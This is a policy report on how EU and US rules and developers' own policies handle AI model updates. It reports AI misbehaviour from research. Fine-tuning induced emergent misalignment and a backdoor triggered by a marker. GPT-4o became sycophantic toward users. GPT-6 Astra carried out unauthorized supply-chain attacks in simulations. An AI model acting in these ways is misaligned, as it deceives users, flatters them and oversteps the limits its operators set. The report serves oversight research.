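The end of Appendix 2 suggests that a similarly safe model hasn't had a full assessment. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has to complete any "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment for the model that relied on it. There would be nothing to complete if the first assessment had already been full. On this reading, a similarly safe model can't become a reference, and every comparison must be with a fully assessed model or one that predates the chapter.

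Measure 1.2 can also be read more loosely. It requires the full process for every model before release, so a developer could argue that it has completed the process once it has done everything required for that model, and that it can then use the model as its next reference. The stricter reading fits the text better, and signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose of reducing systemic risk. Still, the Code does not expressly ban chains in which each model becomes the reference for the next.

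Even if the AI Office accepted chains in which each model is compared with the last, drift would be harder than it is with devices, because each model would need its own internal assessment and couldn't score noticeably higher than the one before. But minor increases are allowed, and they could add up over many steps, as small changes to devices do. Tendencies such as flattery could also drift without raising any benchmark score.

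The rule for failed references is a clear improvement on the 510(k) pathway. It gives the developer six months to find another suitable reference model or meet all the commitments it had skipped. But at the pace of DeepSeek's releases under the name "deepseek-chat", a developer could replace the affected model three times before the deadline.

### Positions on the clause and enforcement so far

In *EU AI Act*, the AI company Hugging Face welcomed the forerunner of Appendix 2 that appeared in the third draft of the Code, and praised the draft for avoiding duplicated work on derived models.

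*Key concerns* proposed a looser test, in which a modified model would have to score no higher than the original in a majority of relevant benchmark categories rather than on every benchmark. It suggested six categories, including autonomy and advanced software engineering. A model could then far exceed the original in those two, match it in the other four, and still qualify. Those two categories probably matter most for cyberattacks and loss of control, so the change would have weakened the clause where it is most needed. The final text still refers to all relevant scores, with the exception for minor increases.

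The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before that date (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

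The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and how they had changed their risk assessments, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about compute use and evaluation results. Both the one-third rule and Appendix 2 depend on such claims.

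There is no known public example of a company relying on Appendix 2, or of the AI Office rejecting such a comparison. Either could easily go unnoticed, because the developer sends its reasons to the AI Office and doesn't have to publish a summary.

### Changes to high-risk AI systems

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, whose purpose could put safety or people's rights at risk. Providers must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, before putting the system on the market. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. According to *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026), a change is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

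Providers can therefore plan for changes in advance, as device makers can with the FDA's change control plans. Suppose a company sells software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. If the original assessment covers retraining on new patient data every three months, within set limits, the company can retrain each time without a new assessment. If it later switches to an architecture it hadn't planned for, and the switch affects compliance, it needs a new assessment. This favors changes that a company can describe years ahead, which are usually small.

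Ferrario and Hatherley warn that permitted changes can still matter to users. A retrained system might stay within its limits overall but become less accurate for one group of patients, and a doctor who had learned when to trust the old version might not find out.

These rules don't apply yet. The EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products, as 高 (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

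## How American rules and developers' own policies treat model updates

American rules leave most of these decisions to the developer. California, New York and Illinois have laws on "frontier" models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. All three states require a public report for new models and some updates, but they don't specify which updates. Federal testing before release is officially voluntary, and the government hasn't published its rules for it.

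### What triggers a report under the state laws

California, New York and Illinois all require a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The quoted phrase appears in California's law, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025), in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. None of the three laws defines "substantially modified".

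Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must fill the gap themselves by publishing a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a report. New York requires them to explain this "in detail". Smaller frontier developers must also produce the report, but they don't have to explain how they decide when one is needed.

California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final amendments to that state's law on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's law takes effect the same day, but many of its duties start a year later, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The delay applies to the framework but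 not the report, so for a year Illinois will require reports on substantially modified models without requiring anyone to explain what "substantially modified" means. This probably matters little in practice, because the large developers already need a framework for California.

A large developer must comply with its own framework, including its definition of a substantial modification. But the laws set no minimum for that definition, and the developer can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

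These laws tilt developers toward small updates only slightly. A substantially modified model needs the same report as a new one, so a developer saves effort only by deciding that an update isn't substantial, and even then it saves little. A smaller developer's report contains facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer also summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident) and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Nobody has to approve the report, and the developer can publish it on the day of release. A company seems unlikely to choose a different architecture to avoid this work. But if a developer decides that an important update isn't substantial, the public could lose its only safety report on that update.

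Some duties apply no matter how new the model is. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

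Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". That list doesn't include "substantially modified", but the state could still influence the term's meaning by deciding how much detail to expect from developers' frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, identifies that decision as one of several still open.

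### Modifications by other companies

All three states count fine-tuning and other later training toward the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8×10^25 FLOP and later adds 3×10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good answers. The total is 1.1×10^26 FLOP, so the developer now has a frontier model and must file a report.

If a different company does the additional training, the resulting frontier model seems to have no frontier developer. California's and New York's definitions cover only a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold, and neither company has done so alone. The EU's rules have a similar gap. New York's law also does not cover companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance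 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

It is less clear how far the original developer remains responsible. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, complains that California's law doesn't rule out duties for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. New York seems to assume that some duties continue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo by the governor that allows a developer reporting an incident with such a model to describe the limits of what it knows. This allowance is sensible, but it doesn't address who should have tested the modified model before its release.

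Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a large model's outputs, is a bigger omission. The smaller model inherits much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed them, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. A distilled model can therefore stay below the threshold however capable it is. Maldonado would replace the threshold with a capability-based definition that the government updates regularly.

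Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, comes closer to the EU's clause on safe reference models. It would protect developers from liability for certain disasters if they hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could skip both documents if it didn't reasonably foresee "any material difference" in capabilities or critical risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated. The bill doesn't require the earlier model to have done well in its evaluation. The exemption also applies only to comparisons with the developer's own earlier models, so a newcomer couldn't use it for its first release.

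### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Under the order, a model is a "covered frontier model" if its ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a threshold set by the director of the National Security Agency. Agencies develop classified tests of this ability.

The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The public launch may come after this limited release.

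Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October that the framework, finished in August, was still secret and that it was unclear which models it covered. The best public account is Axios' *Scoop*, which relies on people briefed at White House meetings. They described covered models as closed-source, with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", but neither term was clearly defined. Officials encouraged companies to share versions as close to public release as possible, rather than early ones.

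If coverage really depends on capability, the framework doesn't favor updates over new architectures. It would cover a fine-tune that made a model much better at hacking, but not a new architecture with modest abilities. However, the framework is reportedly limited to state-of-the-art models, so it could miss an update that makes an older model considerably more dangerous but still less capable than the leading ones. It also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download and fine-tune.

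The order doesn't mention fine-tunes or version updates, and reports about the framework don't clarify how it treats them. It isn't publicly known whether each new version of a covered model gets its own 30-day window, or what happens if the developer changes the model after the government has tested it. A developer that updated its best model monthly would have a version under review almost all the time if each one got the full window. If the government reviewed only the first version, the one it had tested might no longer be in use.

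### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

On June 12, 2026, ten days after the order and before the framework was ready, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. This removed them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The controls applied to existing models, so the department didn't need a new release to intervene. Anthropic has since released newer versions, including Fable 5.2.

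Two weeks later, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. It had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities. The government asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, and OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

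GPT-5.6 was numbered as a routine version update, but it got closer government attention than many entirely new models do. This is consistent with a system that bases scrutiny on capability. But these are only two cases, both involving leading models from leading companies, so they don't show how officials would treat a small fine-tune.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. OpenAI's staged release followed a request, and many companies with less advanced models appear to be outside the framework.

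The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the program is voluntary "in name only". It concedes that no single step created a licensing regime. But in its view the government now decides which standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use them, without authority from Congress. After what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an order. (Conner wrote this article as well as the one on the framework's open questions, so the two aren't independent assessments.)

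The order's denial limits only how people may interpret one section of the order, and it doesn't stop the Commerce Department from using export controls. Anthropic's models became unavailable and OpenAI waited for permission, which for a developer is roughly like licensing. But the think tank itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and no outsider knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. Both cases also predate the August framework, and officials may have become more or less restrictive since.

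A licensing law would at least tell developers which updates need permission. Ariel Dora Stern found that device approvals came faster once the FDA had published guidance, which suggests that the secrecy is itself a burden on developers. A developer planning a new architecture can't tell whether review will take longer than it would for another update.

### The bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, tries to define "substantial modification", which the states left undefined. It describes one as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing weights and adding a new feature. A developer would have to publish a report on any frontier model that was new or substantially modified in this sense.

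Under this definition, a developer that connected an old model to a web browser might owe a report without retraining it. But read literally, the definition leaves out retraining. If a developer put a model through several more months of reinforcement learning and offered it the same way as before, the deployment wouldn't have changed. The developer would owe a report only if the result counted as a new model, and the bill doesn't define "new". The drafters may not have intended this, because they use "substantial modification" for a kind of additional training in defining a frontier model.

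The definition is also circular, since a change is substantial if it necessitates a risk assessment, and somebody has to decide when an assessment is necessary. The bill gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days after enactment to write detailed criteria, which could solve both problems.

Other parts of the bill depend less on what counts as an update. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess their risk management continuously and report at least every six months. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes emergency powers that would apply to any frontier model, old or new. If the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk, the department could suspend or restrict the model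 for 45 days under a provisional order or 90 days under a final one. Developers could challenge an order in court, and no other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. The bill would override much of the three state laws, so a weak federal definition would replace state requirements rather than add to them.

Sponsors introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and as of September 9, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action beyond referral to committees. One cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, Ziosi and colleagues described the federal government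 as still working through these questions.

Senate negotiators have discussed a draft that would go further, requiring developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and letting the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Developers could appeal to a federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized these terms from a Reuters report on September 14, when no text was public. It is therefore unknown whether the government could block an update to a model already on the market, or only a first release.

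### What developers' own policies require

Developers' own safety policies govern most decisions about updates. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised the conditions that trigger a new assessment.

| Developer | Earlier trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024: four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements | February 2026: a risk report every three to six months, plus further analysis when a public release is significantly more capable than the models in the last report |
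| OpenAI | December 2023: more than twice the effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | April 2025: each frontier model released externally, significant changes in how a model is deployed, and updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: six times the effective compute, or three months of progress in fine-tuning | September 2025: the first external release of a new frontier model, and later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |

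Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new architecture lets a developer reach the same performance with half the computation, each operation counts double. In principle, this treats architectural progress and scale alike, but it requires a good estimate of the new architecture's efficiency, which is harder to get when the developer has trained only a few models with it.

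The earlier triggers were crude, but Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's covered months of small improvements even if no single one looked important, which directly protected against design drift. The later versions offer weaker protection because they mostly rely on somebody judging that a gain is significant. Anthropic's regular risk reports avoid part of this problem because they follow a schedule.

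The shift to using judgment is reasonable because a compute threshold can miss a lot. OpenAI's 2025 policy, for example, covers some changes that involve no retraining, such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights or adding significant features. The FRONTIER Act's examples are nearly the same, but its definition leaves out OpenAI's separate trigger for updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable.

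Of the triggers in the table, only OpenAI's 2023 reference to algorithmic breakthroughs comes close to making a new architecture itself a reason for review. Under the others, a new architecture can prompt a review only if it affects capability or if the developer releases the result as a new model.

### Disputes over GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to outside programmers in April 2025 without a system card, the safety report it publishes with its major models. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model, so it wouldn't get a system card. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, argued that the model's better performance made a report more important. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT the next month, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, responded to such criticism by saying that the model offered no new ways to interact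 with it and wasn't more intelligent than o3, which OpenAI had already assessed.

Heidecke's argument essentially compares the new model with a reference product. This works fairly well for dangers that depend on raw ability, such as help with building weapons, because a less able model probably adds little risk. It works less well for how a model tends to behave. The GPT-4o update released the same month as GPT-4.1 also added no new way of interacting, but it was sycophantic.

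Google's dispute was about whether it had released its model. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published the first safety information about three weeks later. In the meantime, it explained that the release was "experimental". Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking a commitment it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google said it was honoring its public commitments.

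Both disputes came before the state laws took effect, and the laws would settle only part of them. OpenAI couldn't avoid a report today by arguing that a model was less capable than its best one, because the laws define a frontier model by its training compute. It could still argue that the model was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, which outsiders usually can't check, or that it was an old model without substantial modifications. Google's argument might be stronger, because California's definition of deployment excludes giving outsiders access for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" a model. A company could try to fit an experimental release into that exception, even one open to millions of people.

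## How much risk a small change to an AI model can carry

Lighter review of updates rests on the assumption that a small change in how a developer makes a model produces a small change in what the model does. Engineers can list the parts of a pump that a new battery affects, but nobody can make a similar list for a language model, since even a little fine-tuning may adjust billions of weights. Researchers therefore have to make small changes and measure the effects, which are sometimes large.

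### A few thousand examples of bad code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of the answers were misaligned. Some called for AI to enslave humans, and others gave users dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is probably the fairer estimate.

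If each example was 500 tokens long, the dataset came to 3 million tokens. For a model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, the EU's threshold of one-third of the original training compute would be about a million times the compute used here.

As a control, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on secure code instead of flawed code, and misaligned answers practically disappeared. They also disappeared in a second control, where the replies contained the same flawed code but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. All three versions received the same amount of training, and the two trained on flawed code differed only in the code's apparent purpose. A reviewer who measured only the size of the change could not have told which version was risky.

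The researchers also trained a version on examples in which the code was insecure only when the request contained a certain marker. About half of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned when the marker was present, compared with fewer than one in a thousand when it was absent. A tester who didn't know about the marker would therefore have passed the model.

The effect, which the researchers call emergent misalignment, doesn't always appear. It was weaker in the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, at about 5% of answers, and almost absent in GPT-4o mini, but later tests found it in about half of GPT-4.1's answers. Training on only 500 different examples produced much less of it, even when the researchers repeated them to keep the total amount of training the same. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) got rates of up to 40% by training models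 on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and saw the effect in a model with only half a billion weights.

Other researchers have found ways to remove or prevent emergent misalignment. A team at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored a model's good behavior. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues reduced the effect by adding to the training examples an instruction that asked for the bad behavior. This fits the security class result, where the user also wanted the flawed reply.

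These researchers all chose harmful data on purpose. A company that fine-tunes on ordinary, carefully checked data is closer to the secure-code control, where nothing went wrong. But code collected from the internet contains many unlabeled security flaws, and a company may not know which of the three datasets its own resembles.

### Advice about urgent symptoms

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice also does narrower damage that is easier to measure. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on incorrect medical advice. On 93 prompts describing urgent symptoms, the model recommended immediate medical help in 27 cases (29.0%) before the fine-tuning and 10 (10.8%) after it. Across three fine-tunes with different random seeds, the rate stayed between 8.6% and 10.8%.

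A control model fine-tuned the same way on correct advice recommended urgent help 36.6% of the time, which wasn't a statistically significant increase. In a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on bad advice cut the rate from 46.2% to 2.2%.

The harmful and harmless fine-tunes of the Qwen model differed only in the quality of the advice they were trained on, so a rule that sorts updates by compute, training method or architecture would put both in the same category. It isn't surprising that a model trained on bad advice gives bad advice. The researchers also counted recommendations by searching for set phrases, which can miss good advice worded differently, and a model that recommends urgent help in only 29% of urgent cases was never fit for medical use.

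The same researchers found a less predictable effect without any training. They added ten worked examples of generic tasks, such as debugging code and planning projects, to the prompt of a model called Steerling-8B. Although none of the examples was about medicine, the model's replies to medical questions then contained on average about half an extra phrase of caution, such as advice to consult a professional. That change is harmless and possibly good, but a developer who added the examples to improve the model's planning would have had no reason to rerun the medical tests.

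### The same recipe with different results

A developer can also make the same change twice and get two different models. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) tested 36 fine-tuning recipes. They define a recipe as everything that determines the outcome of a fine-tune except chance, including the base model, the data and the training settings. They ran each recipe 59 times, for 2,124 runs in total, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the order of the training examples.

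Each run produced a detector that judges whether an answer to a question is made up. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5, and Choi and colleagues counted any score below 0.70 as a failure. One recipe, based on the model RoBERTa-large, averaged 0.884, but almost no run scored near that average. Most reached about 0.97, while 12 of the 59 failed, some with scores close to chance.

Many of the other recipes also failed in some runs despite high averages. Of the 27 recipes with an average above 0.70, 15 failed in more than 10% of runs. A recipe for a much larger model, Qwen3-14B, averaged 0.75 and failed in 7 of 59 runs.

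A recipe that was reliable on one dataset could still fail often on another. BERT-base, an older and smaller model, never failed in 59 runs with 500 training examples, but the same procedure failed in 20 of 29 runs on data from dialogues.

Showing that a recipe is reliable also takes many runs. If one run in ten fails, the chance of seeing no failures in 22 runs is almost 10% (0.9^22 ≈ 0.098). So a developer needs at least 22 runs without a failure to claim, with 90% confidence, that fewer than one in ten fail. To claim with 99% confidence that fewer than one in a hundred fail, it needs 459. Choi and colleagues surveyed the published documentation for 300 fine-tuned models. None gave a failure rate, and only three reported results from more than one run.

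The study measured accuracy, not safety, and most of its models were much smaller than today's chatbots. A developer who tests every version before release would catch a run whose accuracy fell to chance. The results matter more where a regulator approves a retraining procedure in advance and nobody examines each new version closely. If a hospital retrained its emergency software every three months with a procedure as unreliable as the RoBERTa one, the chance of at least one failed version within a year would be about 60%.

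### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how small changes can combine. OpenAI usually tests many minor adjustments separately, then merges the promising ones into one model. The April changes included better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

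During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers using several signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A gradual change in the weights of two signals can cause a sudden change in a model's behavior. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9.

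| Weight of the main signal | Weight of users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.84 |

A drop from 80% to 70% doesn't change which answer wins, but a further drop to 60% reverses the result, and the training then pushes the model toward flattery. Someone who had seen only the first drop could easily conclude that the second was safe.

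The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, including those for behavior, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, although several were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI gave the positive numbers more weight than the testers' impressions.

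The trial with users was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured users' approval, which had helped to cause the problem. OpenAI admitted in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI also gave updates less scrutiny than major releases. It tested for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, when a model might be at the frontier. It used red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, for frontier models and risky new features. It published safety reports for big launches. OpenAI expected this update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. But more review of the same kind might not have helped, because red teamers looking for weapons advice would have had no particular reason to notice flattery.

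The release began on Thursday, April 24, and was complete the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI then changed its process, saying it would treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It also promised to announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations, having concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". These changes are sensible, but tests for sycophancy may not catch a different problem in the next update.

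### A sudden gain in hacking ability

Capabilities can also change sharply between releases. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with an infrastructure fault stopping the twelfth.

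In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the models worked without human help to attack a network whose security design had been reviewed and which had no deliberately planted way in. But nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI also turned off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, so the test measured what the models can do rather than what a member of the public can get them to do.

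GPT-6 Astra may not have been a small change from GPT-5.6 Sol, and their names don't show how much changed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a clearer example. AISI tested one version before release and later received a newer checkpoint (a later saved state of the same model). The newer checkpoint completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change AISI's estimates, even without a new model release. It doesn't report how much extra training the newer checkpoint had received.

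### Whether lighter tests would have caught it

A regulator who wants to review most updates lightly needs a test that takes little effort to run and shows which updates need closer review. The security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on easy and hard tests, so its results give some idea of whether such a test would have worked. The table, with figures from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, shows average success rates, except in the last row, which shows the share of challenges solved.

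| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| 226 challenges on real software and hardware | 15% | 38% |

Success on the short tasks rose only from 94% to 100%, while success on the long attacks more than doubled. The short tasks alone would have shown that something had changed but not how much. GPT-6 Astra also found previously unknown flaws in widely used software that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

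This may be partly because small gains in reliability multiply over a long attack. One of AISI's older simulations has 32 steps. If a model completes each step 94% of the time and can't retry, it finishes all 32 in about 14% of attempts. At 99% per step, that rises to about 72%. Real models can retry and some steps are harder than others, so this only illustrates the principle.

The EU's test for a similarly safe model would probably have worked in this case, because a rise of 15 points on a light benchmark is not negligible. It would work much less well for GPT-6 Astra's successor, because GPT-6 Astra already scores 100% on two of the three kinds of short task. Once a reference model has the top score, a light test can't show that a later model is better at hacking.

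AISI has run into the same limit. Its suite of narrower hacking tasks includes six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable. It allows up to 100 million in its simulated networks, where newer models gain more from the larger allowance than older ones do. A test with a low cap will therefore understate the abilities of the models that have improved most.

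In this case OpenAI noticed the jump anyway. Before launch, it announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability, one level above the "High" rating it had given GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI was already looking closely at hacking, and a minor update to a less prominent model might not get the same attention.

### What outsiders can find out

OpenAI published a detailed account of its GPT-4o mistake because millions of users had noticed it. Less visible changes are hard to study from outside. In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall scored nine AI developers and seven hosts (companies that run other developers' models for customers) on what they disclose about changes to models after release. One researcher scored them using public documents and ordinary access to the models, and the other checked the evidence. The developers averaged 44% of the available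 points. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 out of 37, and Meta lowest, with 8.

All nine developers give their models dated or numbered identifiers. But by the study's scoring, only three document changes in the behavior of an existing version, and only two publicly list which version a general name such as "gpt-5" currently refers to. None of the seven developers with a comparable public chatbot discloses exactly which version the chatbot runs.

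Seven of the nine developers publish numerical safety results, and six compare those results across versions, but outsiders can't match the results to the product. For example, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while programmers use versions with dates in their names. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, and even then some figures in its report came from several internal versions. No developer offered a way to confirm that the model now answering users is the one in the report.

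Outside testers could try to check, but six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it. The same model can also behave differently depending on who runs it. For example, Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters to OpenAI's models by default.

Better records are technically possible. One host, Replicate, labels each model with a code computed from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that the model hasn't changed. Abraham and Bucknall's results show that outsiders would struggle to detect harmful silent updates even if they were common. The results don't show that such updates are common, because the study measured disclosure, not how often or how much models change.

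### How often updates go wrong

Most updates probably change little that matters. In the experiments above, models trained on secure code or correct medical advice showed no significant harm, and some recipes never failed. Bad updates also attract far more attention than good ones, so a list of famous failures makes updates look more dangerous than they are.

The risk of a small change is much harder to quantify. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and had to withdraw one. If those five were a random sample, an 80% confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from about 2% to 58%. That range is too wide for a regulator to judge whether light review is reasonable, and there is no public register of failed updates to narrow it.

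Many updates are meant to fix problems. OpenAI first limited GPT-4o's sycophancy with another small change, the new system prompt. A long review would have delayed that change, as it would have delayed the security fix for ChatGPT Agent. GPT-6 Astra was also safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in some ways. In OpenAI tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. The company also reruns tricks that worked in earlier testing periods to check whether old weaknesses have returned.

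Although GPT-6 Astra was better at refusing harmful requests from users, it was worse at staying within its instructions when nobody had requested harm. In September 2026 AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A longer review might have caught this problem, but it would also have kept users on a model that was easier to trick, though much less capable of serious hacking.

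## How well existing tests work on new architectures

Nearly all large language models use the transformer architecture. Safety testers have built most of their methods for transformers that produce text from left to right, one token at a time, and that write out their reasoning in words, called a chain of thought, before answering a hard problem. Some newer models reason partly in their internal states, some draft a whole passage at once and then revise it, and some keep learning after release.

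### Reasoning in internal states

A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how much computation it can do before producing the next token. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that written reasoning gets around this limit by letting the model write down an intermediate result and read it back at the next step.

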